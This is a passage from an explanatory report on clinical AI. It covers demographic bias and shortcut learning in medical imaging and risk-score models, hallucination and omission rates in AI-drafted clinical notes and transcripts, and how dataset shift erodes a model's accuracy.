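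A newer kind of model learns without disease labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others can build products) that learned from X-rays and their accompanying reports. On 666 images from Stanford, it matched or beat three board-certified radiologists at detecting three findings, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.94. But its rate of missed disease varied more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did.

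The team also tested CheXzero on 48 findings in X-rays from Spain. The share of cases it missed differed by over 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 findings, and by over 20 points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 for 45 findings. Some findings had little more than 100 images, so the figure for any single finding is uncertain. CheXzero is also older than today's foundation models, whose gaps may be larger or smaller. Still, the result shows that developers cannot rely on training without disease labels to remove bias.

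### A label that measures the wrong thing

A model can be biased even if its training data include plenty of patients from every group. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs. The developer had trained the score to predict the next year's medical costs, which seemed reasonable because insurers record costs carefully and sicker patients usually cost more.

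The researchers compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. The score was a much worse measure of illness. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

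The difference arose because the model was trained to predict costs. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poorer access to care, lower trust and the way doctors treat Black patients as likely reasons. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. When the researchers simulated a score that treated equally ill patients alike, the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

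Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

The team then trained new models on the same kinds of input but with different labels, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model's group accounted for a smaller share of all costs (12.1% against 16.5%) but a larger share of all chronic conditions (14.8% against 10.5%), which was closer to what the programme needed.

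The developer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A label that combined cost and health reduced the bias by 84% on one measure. This result is encouraging and the method is easy to copy, but a count of chronic conditions can understate illness in people who seldom see a doctor, because they have fewer diagnoses on record.

Deterioration scores can have a similar problem. If a score is trained to predict transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and staff transfer some patients later than others who are just as ill, the training data will count the patients transferred later as stable when they were already deteriorating.

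### Measurements that are less accurate for some patients

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Nurses rely on it all day, and many risk scores use its reading. A blood test is more accurate but slower and more painful.

The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) summarises EquiOx, a study that compared the two measurements in critically ill adults. The oximeter often read too low. In 20% of observations it read too high, which is more dangerous because the patient looks healthier than they are. Falsely high readings were more likely in Black patients, patients with dark skin, and patients with diabetes, low body temperature or weak blood flow to the finger.

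*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested the devices that England's health service used to monitor COVID-19 patients at home. These devices were also less accurate for people with darker skin, according to BMJ Group's *Home fingertip oxygen monitors less accurate for people with darker skin tones* (2026). An editorial published with the study advised clinicians to interpret such patients' readings with caution. A risk score applies the same arithmetic to every reading unless the developer builds in that caution.

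Researchers used 163,396 pairs of oximeter and blood readings, taken at nearly the same time, to estimate how oximeter errors affect models' predictions. Models that used the blood reading generally did better than models that used the oximeter. Among patients whose oximeter read at least three percentage points too high, sensitivity for death in hospital was 63% with the blood reading and 59% with the oximeter. The loss was modest, perhaps because the models had many other inputs.

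The loss could be larger in a score that depends heavily on oxygen. Staff use the oximeter to decide who needs extra oxygen, so a patient with a falsely high reading may not get any. eCART gives most weight to how much extra oxygen a patient needs, so both the reading and the lack of extra oxygen would make the patient look healthier to the model than they are. Collecting more data from the same devices would not help, since the new readings would have the same error.

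### Shortcuts

Researchers planted the hospital tags on the hand X-rays described earlier as shortcuts, but ordinary training data contain plenty of natural ones. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave an early and clear demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

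A pneumonia classifier trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from both places, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined figure can be higher than both because the AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In most pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from the NIH, so a classifier could rank the pair correctly by recognising the hospital. A model that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861.

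A separate network identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

To show that classifiers exploit this, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

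| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When an image's source hospital was unrelated to the diagnosis, the classifier did about equally well everywhere. The more closely the two were linked, the better the classifier did in tests at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so those figures are imprecise, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the classifier was using the hospital to predict the diagnosis.

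Training a model for a single hospital does not solve the problem. Mount Sinai used one manufacturer's portable scanners on its wards and another's in its emergency department. A neural network could tell the two sets of images apart with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the scanner difference only after looking through the images by hand.

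The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Many teams trained classifiers on COVID-19 X-rays from journal articles and websites and disease-free X-rays from the NIH, so any difference between the sources also separated the two groups perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such classifiers and tested them on images from Spain. They also did the reverse, training classifiers on the Spanish images and testing them on the original set. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) gives AUROCs of about 0.99 on held-back images and between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other set. Since 0.5 is chance, the classifiers lost roughly half or more of their apparent skill.

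DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images. Replacing the left-right marker in a negative image with one from a positive image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two sources tended to stand or lie differently.

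These classifiers probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", because hospitals had laboratory tests for COVID-19. At least one did reach several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can also serve as shortcuts. Cropping out the markers would therefore not be enough to fix such a model.

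External validation exposes a shortcut only if the cue stops working at the new hospital, and some cues work everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so X-rays that show a collapsed lung often show a drain as well. A classifier that relies on drains could score well at any hospital that tests it on old images. It would then miss the untreated patients in the emergency department, who need it most but don't have a drain yet. A developer can catch this by testing the classifier separately on patients without a drain, but only after recognizing that it might be relying on drains.

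Recent evidence suggests that models still often perform poorly at new sites. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, found that specificity fell by up to 24% on outside data, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests. Shortcuts are only one possible cause, since patients and scanners also differ between hospitals. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) still describes models' use of the wrong cues as a major concern for chest X-rays. One of the newer remedies it lists feeds radiologists' eye movements into the classifier along with the image, so that training favours the regions a doctor would examine.

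### Why removing race may not help

Removing race from a model's inputs may do little to reduce racial bias. Some of the hospitals that answered California's attorney general had taken this step, but the cost-based score was biased without ever using race. Its bias came from the label, and the model could reproduce that bias from diagnoses, procedures and past costs. The retrained models also left race out, and the better label still nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group.

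A model can pick up information about a patient's race from an X-ray, even though the image has no entry for race that a developer could delete. Yang and colleagues tested how much CheXzero's internal numbers reveal about age, sex and race, which nobody had trained it to recognise. On 480 images balanced by these characteristics, a simple formula applied to those numbers identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience did little better than chance when they tried to tell race from the same images.

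In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that chest X-ray models that encoded more about patients' age, sex or race also tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations the researchers highlight. However, a model that encodes race does not necessarily use it to predict disease.

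Removing race from a model's inputs can even do harm. If an oximeter tends to read too high in patients with dark skin, a model given data on skin colour could learn that a reading of 94% is a sign of greater risk in those patients. Without that data, it must treat all readings of 94% alike. Race is a crude substitute for skin colour, so a more accurate oximeter would be a better solution. A hospital that also deletes race from its records can no longer check whether the model works equally well for Black and White patients.

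### Fairness corrections at new hospitals

The simplest way for a developer to try to correct a gap in error rates between groups is to set a different alert threshold for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several problems with this. Small groups have too few patients to set a threshold accurately. Each added characteristic also multiplies the number of thresholds, so two sexes, five age bands and six racial groups already require 60. People of the same background may describe their race differently. Sometimes the only way to equalise the error rates is to make the model worse for the group it serves best, which is hard to defend in medicine.

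Equal error rates also conflict with other kinds of fairness. If 5% of patients deteriorated in one group and 2% in another, the example score's PPV would be 30% in the first and 14% in the second, so an alert would mean something different in each group even if their error rates were identical. Equalising PPV would make the error rates unequal. Which kind of equality matters more can't be calculated, so whoever corrects a model has to decide based on its intended use.

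Other corrections change the training. A developer can give small groups more weight, or train a second network to guess the patient's group from the main model's internal numbers and penalise the main model whenever the guess is right. Yang and colleagues compared such methods in 3,456 models trained on the Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the patient characteristic, the method and its settings.

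The corrections worked well on new images from Boston. After ordinary training, the rate of missed cases of enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 80 or over and those aged 18 to 40. Several of the corrections closed this gap with little change in the AUROC. But models with more equal error rates often had larger differences in calibration between groups.

The team then tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness did not carry over reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic that the researchers examined, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another three the link was positive but weak. Results varied widely even between similar tasks. The correlation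 between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs when comparing age groups, but −0.50 for collapsed lung when comparing groups defined by both sex and race.

A model that is fair at one hospital can become unfair at another because its errors increase more for some patients than for others. One model trained on Californian X-rays wrongly reported "no finding" for ill women and ill men at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and only 0.8 for men, so the model missed disease more often in women. A similar gap could open at a single hospital if its patients changed.

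Yang and colleagues found a better way to choose a model for use elsewhere than picking the one with the smallest gap on the developer's own data. Across 42 tests at new sites, models whose internal numbers contained the least information about the patient's group had smaller gaps on average. This is useful advice for developers, but an average doesn't guarantee a smaller gap at a particular hospital. The approach is also unsuitable when a characteristic matters medically, as sex does in breast cancer.

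Later work has not removed the need to check models at each site. CheXzero's gaps appeared in datasets from several countries. The 2025 review of radiology models found that training on data from several hospitals, or adding artificial images, improved results on outside data, in one case raising the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.933. That is a large gain, but the overall AUROC can rise while a subgroup falls further behind. A hospital that buys a model with a good fairness result from elsewhere still needs subgroup results from its own patients, but not every hospital tests for bias.

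## How generative tools invent clinical details

Generative tools that draft clinical notes can invent details, such as a dose nobody mentioned or normal findings from an examination that never took place. Researchers call content a hallucination when the source material does not support it. The source is the conversation for a visit note and the patient's record for a chart summary. A hospital can check a risk score for bias because it eventually learns what happened to each patient, but a drafted note has no recorded outcome to compare it with.

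### From speech or records to a draft

A tool that listens to a visit first transcribes the recording with a speech model. It then puts the transcript and instructions about the note's format into a prompt, the text it sends to a large language model. The language model writes a draft, which the clinician edits and signs. A tool that summarises a chart selects entries from the record and puts those into the prompt instead of a transcript.

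The software has to select which notes to include because some records are very long. According to *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, one in five patients admitted to hospital arrives with a record about as long as *Moby-Dick*, or 206,000 words. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early Epic tool at UC San Diego Health that ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Its input and output together were limited to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 6,000 English words, which is 3% of such a record. The tool drew only on discharge summaries and on doctors' notes from clinics and the emergency department. Newer models accept far more text, but they still can't summarize facts from notes the software leaves out.

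The language model then builds the draft one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it knows, given the prompt and the words already written, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole note is the product of these steps:

P(note | source) = P(w₁ | source) × P(w₂ | source, w₁) × P(w₃ | source, w₁, w₂) × …

Here w₁ is the first token, w₂ the second, and so on. A word becomes more probable if it fits the source or the patterns the model learned from other documents, and no step checks the chosen word against the source. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take amoxicillin and doesn't mention a dose. If a number nearly always follows the drug's name in the notes the model learned from, "500 mg" may be the most probable continuation. The draft then contains a dose the doctor never mentioned, and because each word depends on the earlier ones, the plan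 at the end of the note may repeat it.

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) blame this kind of training, which rewards likely text rather than accurate text. Errors in short words can be the most dangerous. *Practical implementation of generative artificial intelligence systems in healthcare* gives the example of "no fracture" and "fracture", which differ by one word and are both ordinary in a radiology report.

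### Invention, omission and wrong attribution

An invention is a detail that is not in the source. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a Taiwanese tool that sometimes produced an average body temperature that no nurse had recorded. The developers instructed the model not to add new values and required nurses to confirm every note. They still considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and now display the recorded values directly. This is probably the best solution where possible, since copying a number does not require a language model.

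Invented normal findings are harder to notice. A decision-support tool for African clinics stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the clinician's note did not mention hydration. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of the tool's 1,469 responses (3.4%). In 14 of the 50, the tool misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. For instance, it took "FGC" to mean "female genital circumcision" instead of "fair general condition".

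Wrong attribution links a real fact to the wrong person, time or cause. A note might list a mother's breast cancer as the patient's own. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated record stated that a doctor had increased diabetes treatment because the patient's control was getting worse. The doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. A quick look at the medication list would have seemed to confirm the summary's explanation, because the dose had gone up.

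Note-drafting tools may omit details more often than they invent them. Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of a note-drafting set-up. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports the study's hallucination rate as 1.47% and its omission rate as 3.45%. The clinicians judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment. Pimenta works at Tortus AI, a London company with a commercial interest in such tools.

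### Sentences that nobody spoke

The best-known evidence on transcription concerns Whisper, a speech model that OpenAI released in 2022. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used it to transcribe 13,140 short audio clips in spring 2023. The clips came from research interviews, not medical visits, with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Participants talked about their lives or retold stories such as Cinderella.

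The researchers transcribed each clip twice, some days or weeks apart. Software picked out clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, and the researchers checked those by hand. They confirmed invented phrases or sentences in 187 clips, or 1.4%. When one speaker said only a few words about bread and peanut butter, Whisper transcribed them almost correctly and then added a different recipe in each transcript. In another clip, it added a question about a woman's handicap to a story about a doctor's appointment.

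Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the faulty transcripts as harmful because they contained violence, false associations such as made-up names or illnesses, or false authority such as a link to a website. This definition of harm is broad, and a stray "thanks for watching" in a clinic note would be more embarrassing than dangerous. But the 1.4% rate is probably too low, because the method missed any invention that was the same in both transcripts.

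Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from people without it. Pauses may be one reason. Silence or background noise gives Whisper little evidence about the next word, so it relies more on which words usually come next in text. On average, 41% of a clip contained no detectable speech in the aphasia group, compared with 15% in the other group. This difference explains only part of the gap in inventions. In the researchers' statistical model, it raises the odds of an invention by about 28%, and aphasia raises them by about a further 44%, although the second estimate is uncertain. A stroke clinic could therefore get a higher error rate than the developer's average suggests.

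When the team retested the 187 clips in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. The researchers also found no comparable problem in speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen the 187 clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favored the other services.

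Later work suggests the problem is more general. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that four other speech models produced text for 25% to 36% of noise-only files, which should have blank transcripts. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3, a newer version, on clips without speech. These rates do not apply to whole notes, because recordings of visits are mostly speech, but a doctor who examines a patient in silence creates the same conditions for a minute or two. Whisper's errors can also spread to other products, because developers have trained newer speech models on its transcripts, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out.

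An invented sentence in the transcript is especially hard to catch later. The language model cannot distinguish it from real speech, and a reviewer who checks the note against the transcript will find that the two agree. Finding the error would require the recording, which the tool may not have kept.

### How often drafts contain errors

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint from the Mount Sinai hospital group in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues examined 706 summaries that Epic's inpatient tool wrote for 445 hospital stays. They built software that split each summary into single statements and flagged those it classified as hallucinations. After developing the software on 30 summaries, they compared its results with physicians' judgements on five more, and the two agreed on 96.95% of 295 statements. The software then flagged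 11.79% of the 40,452 statements in the other 671 summaries.

That works out at about 60 statements per summary, with seven flagged. Since the software and the physicians disagreed on about 3% of statements, the physicians' figure could plausibly have been between 9% and 15%. Even that range is uncertain because it comes from only five summaries. The rate also doesn't measure how many of the flagged statements could have harmed a patient. Still, even at 9%, a typical summary would contain about five unsupported statements.

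The same tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which seems too harsh. In *AI for Clinicians*, Epic says its Inpatient Insights feature, apparently the same tool, highlights important updates from recent data, and most old notes are irrelevant to that purpose. But a doctor would be wrong to treat the output as a summary of the patient's whole history.

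Studies of other tools report very different rates, partly because they count different things. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith et al., 2025), emergency physicians reviewed GPT-4 summaries of 100 visits. They found at least one hallucination in 42% of the summaries and at least one omission in 47%. They rated the average error at 0.57 on a seven-point scale of potential harm, and rated only three errors as capable of causing permanent harm or worse.

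| Source | Unit | Who judged | Share with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Audio clip of about one sentence | Researchers, after a software filter | 1.4% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence in a drafted note | Clinicians | 1.47% |
| Mount Sinai preprint | Single statement in a chart summary | Software that researchers had compared with physicians | 11.79% |
| Kornblith and colleagues | Whole summary of an emergency visit | Emergency physicians | 42% |

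A low hallucination rate per sentence can produce a high rate per note. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, a note of 30 sentences has a 36% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853³⁰), close to the 42% that Kornblith and colleagues found. The Mount Sinai rate is much higher however the rates are converted, possibly because of the tool, the length and complexity of inpatient records, or a stricter definition. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review of 21 sources, did not combine their results into one rate because the sources defined hallucination differently and studied different models and settings.

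Clinicians also make mistakes in notes. In the comparison that included the diabetes example, reviewers found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians' summaries. A hospital should therefore judge a tool's drafts against its own staff's notes rather than expect them to be free of errors. Because a tired doctor is more likely to forget a blood test than to invent one, the hospital should compare the kinds of error as well as the number.

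### Why two drafts of the same case differ

At Mount Sinai, the researchers compared 385 pairs of summaries in which the tool had generated the second to replace the first. Only 32.7% of the pairs had identical wording, and 37.9% had the same meaning. New entries in the record would justify some changes, but a language model can also produce different outputs from the same prompt.

One reason is that the software often picks the next token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature *T*, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 78%, 20% and 2%, so the software picks the most probable word more often. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable word. The output can still vary,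 because tiny rounding differences can decide a near-tie between two words, and one changed word early in a note can alter everything after it. Koenecke and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and still got different inventions from the same clip.

Developers can use this variation to find errors. Content that appears in one draft but not the next is suspect, and Koenecke and colleagues found most of their examples this way. The check misses any error that the model makes every time, such as misreading "FGC".

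Switching to a new version of a model can change the error rate far more than running the same version again. In the emergency department study, 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors, compared with 10% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Changing the prompt can also reduce errors. Kim and colleagues report that the share of hallucination-free responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 87.6% to more than 97% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. A hospital also can't assume that a medical model is safer. Across the 11 models they tested, the median share of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for general-purpose models and 51.3% for medical ones.

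Much better models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date. But an accuracy figure still applies to only one combination of model, prompt and selection of notes, and developers have to retest a product after changing its foundation model.

### What doctors catch

Hospitals usually rely on the clinician who signs a note to correct its errors. This is difficult with generated text because the model writes true and false sentences by the same process and in the same confident style. An odd phrase or a gap in a person's notes may show that the writer was unsure, but a dose invented by a model looks like a real one. Omissions are also hard to spot because nothing on the page marks them. To find these errors, the reviewer has to remember the visit or go back to the source, and checking every sentence against the source could take longer than writing the note.

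*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department that measured the errors doctors missed. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents that either staff assembled from standard templates or an open-weight language model drafted on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. The researchers compared the drafts with the final versions.

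| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Doctors corrected | Left in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The numbers are small, but the gap is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from 61% to 93% for additions and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations. A likely explanation is that an added claim stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation looks like a tidier version of something in the chart.

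None of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy that the raters considered seriously consequential, and families understood both kinds of document about equally well. The trial is therefore better evidence of imperfect checking than of harm. It also shows that a hospital can't measure safety by counting edits, since 20 of the 44 errors remained even though doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts.

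Doctors can edit AI drafts lightly and still leave errors in them. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested an Epic tool on 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written summaries, but senior doctors who reviewed the edited versions found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes.

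A pilot at Stanford had more favourable results. Over ten weeks, a tool emailed overnight drafts of discharge summaries to hospital doctors on a unit with 11 attending physicians. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that hallucinations were rare and that doctors generally rated the drafts as low risk. According to TechTarget, the researchers acknowledged that frequent omissions were still the biggest obstacle. The safety ratings came from the doctors who received the drafts. They had the advantage of knowing their patients well, but their ratings could not reflect errors they overlooked.

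Independent audits are scarce. A review in *The Lancet Digital Health* covered 52 studies, published between 2023 and 2026, of AI scribes, which listen to visits and draft the notes. Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, reports that only four were randomised trials and that few formally checked the notes for accuracy. Those that did found substantial error rates, and omissions were a recurring problem. Hardly any studies graded the harm that errors could cause, and few described room noise or microphone position, both of which affect the transcript. Clinicians were consistently satisfied with the tools, which is good evidence that scribes relieve them of an unpleasant task but weak evidence of accuracy, since clinicians may not have seen the errors.

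### The rule of three

A hospital that checks 300 randomly chosen notes and finds no serious errors can't conclude that the tool never makes them. If the true rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* notes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tool that makes a serious error in 1% of notes would therefore pass this test with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about one time in 20.

Statisticians turn this into a simple rule. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

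upper limit for *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval when the reviewers have found nothing.

| Notes checked, no errors found | Rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

At the example hospital with 10,000 admissions, a rate of 1% would mean 100 discharge summaries a year with a serious error, so 300 clean notes offer limited reassurance. By the same rule, the children's emergency trial, which found no serious discrepancies in 58 AI-assisted records, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

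The rule works only if the reviewers catch every error and the sample resembles the notes the hospital will produce later. If the reviewers caught only 27% of errors, as the doctors did with abbreviations, 300 apparently clean notes would show only that the rate was probably below 3.7%. And if those notes all came from routine check-ups, they would reveal little about notes from a stroke clinic.

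### The accuracy claims of Pieces Technologies

In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts patient summaries inside the EHR. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product and that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. The settlement, which California's letter about model cards refers to, focuses on the company's advertising, including a claim that its "critical hallucination rate" was less than 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the product was less accurate than advertised.

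Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately. The settlement did not establish the true rate, so the public record does not show who was right.

If the rate is per summary, the rule of three means reviewers would have to check 300,000 summaries without finding a critical hallucination to support the claim. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. If they found one, they would need to check about 474,000 in total. Pieces had 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a test. A rate just under the advertised limit would still mean up to 54 critical hallucinations among them.

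A company could have software do the checking, but the software makes errors too. The Mount Sinai detector disagreed with physicians on about 3% of statements, or 3,000 in every 100,000, far too many to confirm a rate of one in 100,000. The claim also depends on what counts as "critical". Asgari and colleagues' results imply that about 0.65% of sentences contained a significant hallucination, roughly 650 times the rate Pieces advertised. The products, units and definitions differ, so this comparison doesn't prove the claim false, but a hospital that sees such a low figure should ask how many summaries people read to calculate it.

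## How changes in patients and practice make a model less accurate

A true claim about a model's accuracy can go out of date, because it reflects the patients, equipment and treatments at the time of the test. Dataset shift, or drift, is a difference between the data a developer built a model on and the data the model now receives. It can suddenly make a model's predictions unreliable or do no harm, depending mainly on what has changed.

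### What can shift

Let X stand for a patient's inputs, such as age, breathing rate and blood results, and Y for the outcome, such as whether the patient deteriorates. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is. P(Y) is the share of patients with the outcome, and P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome for patients with particular inputs. P(X, Y) describes how inputs and outcomes occur together, and it splits up in two ways:

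P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Any change in P(X, Y) is a shift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines three pure cases by what changes and what stays the same.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a hospital's patients might become older, while a patient of a given age and condition remains as likely to deteriorate as before. In the earlier example, the score caught 62% of deteriorating patients over 80 and 82% of the others, and the over-80s made up a tenth of the 500 who deteriorated. If their share rose to 40%, the score would catch 370 of the 500 instead of 400, and its sensitivity would fall from 80% to 74%, even though it was calculated in the same way. If the score had worked equally well at all ages, this change would not have lowered its sensitivity.

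Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. The disease becomes rarer or more common, but patients with it look the same as before, and so do those without it. Sensitivity and specificity therefore stay the same, but the positive predictive value (PPV) and calibration change.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the model's inputs. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 patients with a certain pattern of vital signs used to deteriorate, and a new treatment prevents half of those cases. The model still predicts a 30% risk for these patients, but their real risk is now 15%. A model built before the treatment existed cannot account for it, even if the record shows who received it.

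Real changes often fit more than one definition. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, give the view of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. They count the arrival of COVID-19 vaccines, for example, as covariate shift caused by a hidden variable, because early diagnostic models did not have vaccination as an input. It could equally be concept shift, because the same cough and temperature pointed to a different chance of infection once many patients were vaccinated.

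EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model described earlier, was affected by two kinds of shift at once. The death rate fell while the model's average prediction rose. Under pure label shift, the average prediction would have fallen too, since fewer patients would have resembled those who die. Patients must have had higher-risk characteristics, so P(X) had changed, and they died less often despite this, so P(Y|X) had changed too. Presumably surgeons were operating on sicker people and getting better results.

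### When deterioration becomes rarer

Label shift is the easiest kind to show with numbers. Suppose deterioration at the example hospital falls from 5% of admissions to 2%, perhaps because sicker patients now go to another site. The score still flags 80% of patients who deteriorate and 10% of those who do not.

| | 5% deteriorate | 2% deteriorate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 500 | 200 |
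| True alerts | 400 | 160 |
| Missed patients | 100 | 40 |
| Patients who do not deteriorate | 9,500 | 9,800 |
| False alerts | 950 | 980 |
| All alerts | 1,350 | 1,140 |
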